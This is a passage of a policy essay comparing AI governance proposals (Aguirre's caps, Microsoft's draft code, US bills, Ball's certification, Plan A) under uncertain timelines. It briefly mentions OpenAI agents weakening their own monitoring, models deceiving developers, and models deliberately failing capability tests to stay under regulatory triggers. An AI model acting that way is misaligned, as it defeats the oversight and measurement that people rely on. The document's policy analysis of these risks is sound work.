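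O'Shaughnessy wanted leaders to ask whether fear of superintelligence was taking resources from known problems, justifying very costly measures, or shutting people out of the debate. These questions do not depend on his forecasts. In 2023, for example, AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House that covered only models more powerful than any then available, which left out products already on sale. California's SB 53 avoids that mistake by covering large models already in use. O'Shaughnessy directed his warning about cost at proposals to require companies to get a licence before training an advanced model, which he thought would hurt small firms and open-source developers.

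### Keeping AI a tool by law

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) proposes similar restrictions. He believes that AI better than people at almost everything could be a few years away and that nobody could control it. He wants governments to forbid it and let companies build "Tool AI" instead.

Aguirre defines AGI as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous but does only one thing. A small language model can discuss almost anything but is neither very capable nor independent. AlphaGo plays the board game Go superbly but does nothing else. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* counts these among the least worrying kinds of AI. Aguirre would require careful management of systems with two of the properties and prohibit those that combine all three at or above the level of the best people.

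He would enforce this through four measures:

1. *Accounting for computing power.* Developers would measure and report how much they use to train and run AI, and others would verify the figures.
2. *Hard caps.* The law would limit computing power for both training and operation. Security features in the chips, like those in modern phones, would help to enforce the limits.
3. *Strict liability.* The developer of a system with all three properties would pay for any harm it did, even if the developer had taken every reasonable precaution. Developers of weaker or narrower systems would get protection from this rule.
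4. *Tiered regulation.* The most dangerous systems would need extensive guarantees of safety before anyone developed them, and others would face lighter rules.

Strict liability would change what companies choose to build. Suppose an agent wrongly empties a customer's bank account. Under ordinary negligence law, the customer might have to prove that the developer was careless, which is difficult when nobody understands why the agent did it. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay even without that proof, so it would have a reason to sell a tool that can prepare payments but not send them.

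Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little if AI remained a tool. Scientists could use powerful narrow tools, and society could still decide to build AGI later if someone found a safe way. He accepts that cures for some diseases would come more slowly, and that many people would still lose their jobs. He also wants any autonomous tool to come with a guarantee, with a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers already provide such numbers for other dangerous equipment. He hopes mathematical proofs will eventually show, for instance, that a person can always switch an AI system off.

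Keep the Future Human says only that AI tools are probably manageable, provided they stay about as capable as the best systems of early 2025. METR's time horizon for the leading models grew about twelvefold in the following year, so the systems now on sale may already exceed that level.

### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft is trying to design its AI models to stay under human control. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that models must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. For example, if an agent needs a locked file to finish a report, it should stop and say so instead of looking for another way in.

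Unlike Aguirre's proposal, Microsoft's draft code sets no limit on how capable or general a model may become. It also needs no new law or treaty, so Microsoft could adopt it quickly. But the company had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development only from 2027. The code's ranking of priorities is also an instruction, and models do not always follow instructions as intended, as OpenAI found with its monitoring. To meet Aguirre's standard, Microsoft would have to show how often its models break the code and why anyone should trust that figure.

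### Enforcement, rivalry and demand

Aguirre and his critics disagree about whether anyone could enforce a limit. Aguirre points out that only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so governments could enforce limits through those companies. Narayanan and Kapoor say AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to uranium. Both are partly right, because training the largest models takes enormous numbers of chips, which are hard to hide, but a government cannot easily stop people from running a model they have already downloaded.

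A fixed cap would also become less effective as training methods improved. If a forbidden system took ten times the legal limit of computing power to train, and better methods cut that requirement by two thirds each year, the system would fit under the cap in a little over two years. Regulators could keep lowering the cap, but they would then restrict more and more ordinary computing.

Rivalry between states makes agreement difficult. The United States and China might each reject a cap unless they could verify that the other was keeping to it. *Keep the Future Human* replies that a race to AGI only decides "which nation superintelligence gets first", because the winner would not control what it had built. A government that believed this would have little reason to race, but one that expected to keep control might see a decisive advantage in cheating. The proposal therefore depends on persuading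 rival leaders of the danger as well as on inspecting their chips.

Aguirre and Microsoft both face the problem that customers may prefer less cautious AI. If one of two equally capable office agents stops 20 times a day for three minutes of human attention and the other never stops, the first takes up an hour of its user's day, and many firms would choose the second until it made an expensive mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor have some evidence that reckless companies do worse in the market. Among makers of driverless cars, the cautious Waymo leads, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its driverless car unit. But they also explain that social media went differently because everyone can see a crash and identify the car, whereas researchers still argue about what a news feed does to its users. If an agent makes thousands of decisions a day that are each slightly worse than a person's,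 the harm may be similarly hard to identify.

### Which premises they reject

The authors who defend the tool view dispute different parts of the case for early action:

| | HLMI may arrive within the life of current policy | Much policy assumes AI is a tool | The assumption fails for general, autonomous systems | Repair may come too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Doubt that it would be a turning point | Accept, and mostly approve | Reject | Mostly reject, but worry about misuse |
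| Mueller | Rejects | Does not dispute | Rejects | Rejects, as far as it concerns AGI |
| AI Now Institute | Treats as unproven marketing | Does not dispute | Does not address directly | Worries about delay over present harms |
| O'Shaughnessy | Doubts | Does not dispute | Doubts, since people still direct AI | Does not address |
| Aguirre | Accepts | Does not dispute | Accepts | Accepts |
| Microsoft's draft code | No position | No position | Treats as a danger to design against | No position |

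Nobody listed in the table denies that much current policy treats AI as a tool. Aguirre can accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion, because he wants laws that prevent HLMI rather than laws that would work once it existed. If his caps failed, though, governments would need the second kind.

The remedies also conflict over open models. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour letting developers publish them, so that defenders have good tools and a few companies do not control the technology. They admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and advise governments to be ready to change course. *Keep the Future Human* proposes restricting such releases, because users can remove the safety measures from a model they have downloaded. Allowing open release would be the hardest policy to reverse, because governments cannot recall a model once the public has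 copies of it.

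## Choosing policy when the date is uncertain

A government that cannot tell whether HLMI will arrive in 2029 or 2073 still has to decide what to do now. It can compare the cost of preparing with the loss that preparation might prevent, much as a town can decide whether to build a flood wall without knowing when the next flood will come.

### A simple decision rule

Preparing early is worthwhile if:

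p × e × L > c

Here p is the chance that HLMI arrives before the government could rebuild its policy, L is the loss if it does and nobody has prepared, e is the share of that loss that preparation would prevent, and c is the cost of preparation.

The relevant forecast depends on how long rebuilding takes. Europe's first duties for high-risk AI will take effect more than six years after they were proposed, so a government that began a similar project today would finish around the middle of 2033. Adamczewski's combined survey forecast gives a 20% chance that machines could do all human work by 2048, which implies, very roughly, 5% by 2033. Ege Erdil gives a 20% chance that AI will be better than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it at over 50%. Their milestone is easier to reach than HLMI, which biases their figures upward as estimates of p, but the shorter period they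 cover biases them downward.

A modest value for e is 10%. A new law might have a 50% chance of covering the system that causes the trouble and a 50% chance of proper enforcement if it does. If it would then prevent 40% of the damage, e is 50% × 50% × 40%, or 10%. With that value, the most a government should pay to prepare is:

| p | Forecast | If L is $100 billion | If L is $1 trillion | If L is $100 trillion |
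|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Adamczewski, rough estimate for 2033 | $0.5 billion | $5 billion | $500 billion |
| 20% | Erdil, before 2029 | $2 billion | $20 billion | $2 trillion |
| 50% | Kokotajlo, before 2029 | $5 billion | $50 billion | $5 trillion |

Using the earliest of these forecasts instead of the latest multiplies the answer by ten. Lowering e from 10% to 1% would cancel that increase, and the three values of L differ by a factor of a thousand. An error of a few years in the date matters even less. On Adamczewski's figures, the chance of full automation rises by just over one percentage point a year between 2048 and 2073, so a five-year error would change p by about six points.

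The date matters most for measures of moderate cost. If L is $1 trillion and e is 10%, a measure costing $1 billion is worthwhile under all three forecasts, and one costing $200 billion is not worthwhile under any of them. Adamczewski's readers and Kokotajlo's readers would reach different decisions only about measures costing between $5 billion and $50 billion.

### Limits of the rule

People disagree about L far more than about p, so a better forecast of the date would not settle their argument. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a researcher who resigned from Anthropic warned in September that AI could kill everyone within a decade. President Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

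The cost of preparing is also uncertain. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. If the estimate is right, state laws are a very expensive way to prepare.

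Preparation can do harm too. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in a pseudonymous opinion newsletter, gives the hypothetical example of a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months. The shortage would prevent new bridges almost as effectively as a ban. If too few auditors had licences to assess AI, large companies could afford to wait, but new ones might run out of money. This harm would happen whether or not HLMI arrived, so all of it belongs in c. Other harms could make e negative. For instance, an agency with complete control over AI would be valuable to anyone trying to seize a government.

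The rule also gives absurd answers when L is enormous. If L is the death of eight billion people and each life is valued at $10 million, L is $80,000 trillion. A one-in-a-million chance of that loss would justify spending $8 billion on a measure that prevented a tenth of it. One could argue equally well that there is a one-in-a-million chance that slowing AI would leave humanity without the cure for a fatal pandemic. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A sensible precaution is to ignore probabilities that no evidence supports. The case for preparing for HLMI does not depend on them, since p is several per cent even in the late forecasts. The chance that HLMI would kill everyone is much harder to estimate.

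### Measures that suit many dates

Some measures have benefits that do not depend on HLMI. A government can subtract those benefits from c. If nothing is left, the measure is worthwhile at any value of p.

Incident reporting is a good example. The Australian government would have wanted to hear promptly about the breach of its Medicare portal whatever it believed about HLMI. But it matters how a law defines an incident. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that two members of Congress released in June 2026, would have required developers to report any failure of a model's safeguards within 15 days. That would probably have covered the OpenAI agents that weakened the company's monitoring. The FRONTIER Act, which replaced it in July, defines incidents more narrowly. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists a model's deception of its developer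 as an incident only if it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased, much as California's law does.

Expertise in government is useful under any forecast, because officials who understand AI can correct a bad rule sooner. The June draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal body that tests AI, $100 million a year. Its current budget is $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The draft would also have let the centre pay technical experts up to the vice president's salary, which would have helped it compete for staff with the companies it studies.

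Better information makes later decisions easier. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office describes a plan to forecast employment two, four and eight years ahead in at least 15 occupations that AI is likely to affect. The Labor Department would give a range for each forecast and keep a public record of how accurate the forecasts were. Employers would also have to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. If adoption turned out to be slow, policymakers would see from these figures that expensive help for displaced workers could wait.

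Protection against ordinary misuse, which Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience, also helps if AI stays a tool. The draft would have funded security work by the volunteers and small teams who maintain widely used free software. That work would help in either case, because a criminal with a simple program can exploit the same flaws that an advanced agent could.

Some policies cannot wait for a cheap measure to reveal more. For example, the bargain between rival powers that MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss has to be made before anyone knows who will win.

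### Duties triggered by capability

Europe's high-risk duties begin in December 2027 whatever AI can do by then. A capability trigger makes a duty begin when AI reaches a certain level instead, so lawmakers don't have to predict the year. It works in four steps:

1. The law names an ability and a way to measure it.
2. It sets a threshold and the duties that apply above it.
3. Testers measure each new model before anyone relies on it, and again after important changes.
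4. If a model crosses the threshold, the duties begin.

For example, a law might require outside security checks once a model's 50% time horizon reached 160 hours, about a month's work. The horizon would grow from 12 hours in February 2026 to 160 hours by January 2027 if it doubled every 89 days, or by February 2028 if it doubled every 196 days. If progress stopped, the checks would never be required and companies would pay only for testing.

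This trigger would already have failed, because METR's measurements are unreliable above 16 hours. A regulator could not tell a model with a 40-hour horizon from one with a 400-hour horizon. The test has become too easy to reveal differences between strong models, a problem known as saturation. A law could presume that a model has crossed the threshold whenever the test cannot show otherwise. Developers would then have a reason to pay for harder tests, although some harmless models would have to meet the duties in the meantime.

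Developers could also game the measure. They normally want high scores, but a trigger would give them a reason to want low ones. A company could test its model with poor software tools or too little time, or train it to fail at the kinds of task in the test. A model with aims of its own might fail deliberately. Independent testers with secret tasks would make this harder, as would using several measures. Lawmakers could add a trigger based on events, so that if a model broke into a real company's network, the stricter duties would apply whatever its score.

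Most current laws avoid these difficulties by using computing power as a substitute for ability. Computing power is easier to check, but according to Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, many thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models. These were among the most advanced models available, but they gained much of their ability from further training after the main training run. Fixed thresholds can also catch too much, since small firms can soon build what was recently the most advanced model and may be unable to comply.

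The June draft avoids the first problem by counting later training towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act does the same and would let officials raise the threshold, which would spare small firms. But Trahan's summary doesn't mention letting officials lower it, which they would need to do if a new method produced dangerous models with much less computing power.

Ball prefers duties that apply to a whole company, covering all its models and how it uses them internally. A company is easier to identify than a model that changes every week, but such duties, like the new state laws, could miss small developers.

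### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote the June draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). It proposes that companies that develop the largest models and have revenue above $500 million should publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire a licensed auditor to assess them at least every six months. If a model developed new abilities that made an earlier finding invalid, the auditor would have seven days to report it. The government could revoke an auditor's licence if advances in AI had made the auditor's methods obsolete.

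Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* calls these audits stronger than those in Illinois, because the auditor would judge whether a company's plan was good enough as well as whether the company followed it. The draft does not require companies to follow the auditor's advice, though a Trahan aide told Transformer that the final bill would.

The auditor's standard resembles the decision rule in that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, allowing for the probability and size of both. It therefore has the same weaknesses. A developer that expected its model to cure most cancers could justify a very large risk, and two competent auditors with different views of L could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

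The draft best suits HLMI that arrives in the late 2020s. If Congress had passed it in January 2027, developers would have had until January 2028 to hire auditors. The transparency rules and the centre that licenses the auditors would have ended in January 2030. The draft would have done little if HLMI had arrived in 2027, and its usefulness after 2029 would have depended on Congress renewing it.

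The draft would have cost little if HLMI came late. Three years of funding for the centre comes to $300 million. With L at $1 trillion, that spending is worthwhile at any p above 3%, even if e is only 1%. This calculation excludes developers' spending, but McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that most companies that only use AI would have no new duties under these rules.

The states stood to lose more, because they would have had no power to regulate AI development for three years. Transformer reports that critics feared this would also block some laws protecting children. House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) adds that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the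 dangers of advanced AI. On 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, made a similar complaint about the FRONTIER Act, objecting that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

Anton Leicht, whom Transformer cites, thought the bargain might still be worth making because it would start building federal expertise at once. That argument gets stronger as p rises. Someone who expects HLMI in 2060 has time to wait for a better bill.

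Congress has not passed any version. The draft was split into 11 bills, and as of September none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules are in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which requires the strongest audits only of companies with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. It also lets the government suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days.

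On 19 November, Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws remain in force, which would answer much of Fiefia's objection. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that officials could also order developers to correct inadequate safeguards.

### Ball's private certification

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposes a voluntary scheme in which the government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers that met a high standard of care. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. If a criminal used a certified company's model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital might be unable to sue the company.

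Ball argues that nobody can know what rules advanced AI will need, so lawmakers should set up a process for making rules instead of writing the rules themselves. Under his proposal, private bodies could revise their standards without waiting for Congress and would compete to find better methods. This suits a wide range of possible dates for HLMI, and particularly the years before it arrives, when AI is changing quickly. Ball expects that a different system may be needed after that. The proposal covers software and leaves robots to existing law, so it would not deal with all of HLMI.

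A company's decision to join would depend on how likely it thought a lawsuit was. Suppose certification cost $20 million a year. A developer that put its annual chance of losing a $5 billion case at 1% would expect to lose $50 million a year, so it should join. One that put the chance at 0.1% would expect to lose only $5 million and should stay out. The scheme could therefore miss a careless company that underestimated its risk. The protection also concerns misuse by customers, so it gives developers less reason to worry about harm that a model causes autonomously.

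If HLMI came late, the government would have spent little, but in every year until then people harmed by misuse would have lost a route to compensation. Aguirre, who favours strict liability for the most dangerous systems, would object to that. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, wants the government itself to review the most advanced models. According to Amuse on X, he thinks outside audits alone are not enough. That objection is even stronger against audits that companies can decline. Ball distrusts government licensing. Transformer quotes him calling a June executive order on voluntary testing a mistake because it prepared the way for a licensing system.

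### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project makes a far more ambitious proposal in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends this course but does not predict that it will happen.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains how the two governments could cooperate without trusting each other:

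1. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can make.
2. They find the existing chips from sales records and the electricity that large data centres use. The authors think they could find 98.5%.
3. They move the chips to data centres that both countries can inspect.
4. They set a limit on how capable AI may become, and raise it together as safety improves.
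5. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as able as the greatest human geniuses, and use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should also disclose everything except the numbers that make up the trained model, so that outsiders could check their safety work.

Plan A is designed for a world that would otherwise have superintelligence by 2030, so it suits an early date. It suits a late one badly, partly because the agreement could not last indefinitely. Alexander notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years, and that a country could secretly build dangerous AI with the missing 1.5% of chips in somewhat over a decade. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2060, an agreement signed in 2028 might collapse long before it was needed.

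A late date would also make the delay expensive. Suppose controls on chips lowered world economic growth by a tenth of a percentage point a year for ten years. In a world economy of $120 trillion, the lost output would total about $6.6 trillion. If e were 10% and p were 50%, the plan would be worthwhile only if L exceeded $132 trillion, slightly more than a year of world output. If p were 5%, L would have to exceed 11 years of output. Someone who thinks unprepared HLMI could kill everyone would accept the plan in both cases, while someone who expects a bad recession would reject it in both.

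Alexander replies that the slower path would still bring extraordinary growth, with cures for cancer by 2035. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, finds the economic forecasts overly optimistic "but not crazy", and thinks the plan would hold up even if the economic effects were much smaller. Alexander concedes that if AI only produces some clever inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything". A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that in that case the plan would have delayed useful inventions for no reason. The limit on AI's abilities would do little harm if AI never came near it, but the controls on chips would affect ordinary uses from the start.

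Other critics think Plan A is too weak. In a forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one reader argued that researchers would probably discover a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, which inspecting data centres could not prevent. The reader wanted governments to restrict the sharing of research. The authors replied that the plan already includes efforts to slow such discoveries, and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. They also took seriously a stricter alternative, Plan S, which aims for a much longer delay, and said it might be better.

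The political obstacles are large. Trump rejected the AI companies' own calls for a slowdown in September, and another reader doubted that politicians would connect AI policy with China at all. These obstacles lower e in the decision rule, because a plan that governments are unlikely to adopt prevents little on average.

| Proposal | Dates it suits | Cost if HLMI is late | Who objects |
|---|---|---|---|
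| Great American AI Act | 2028–2029, or later if Congress renews it | About $300 million for the federal centre, companies' compliance costs and three years without new state rules on development | Some safety groups, House Democrats, state legislators |
| Ball's certification | Most dates before HLMI | Less compensation for victims of misuse | Supporters of strict liability or government review |
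| Plan A | Superintelligence around 2030 | Possibly trillions of dollars in delayed benefits | People who expect slow progress, and people who want a longer halt |

A government could prepare for Plan A without adopting it. Alexander estimates that the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to develop. If a government paid for that work now and AI progressed slowly, it would have wasted only that money. If p rose sharply, it could open negotiations already able to check the other side's promises. Without the equipment, two governments that both wanted to slow down might spend the first year or two unable to prove that they had.
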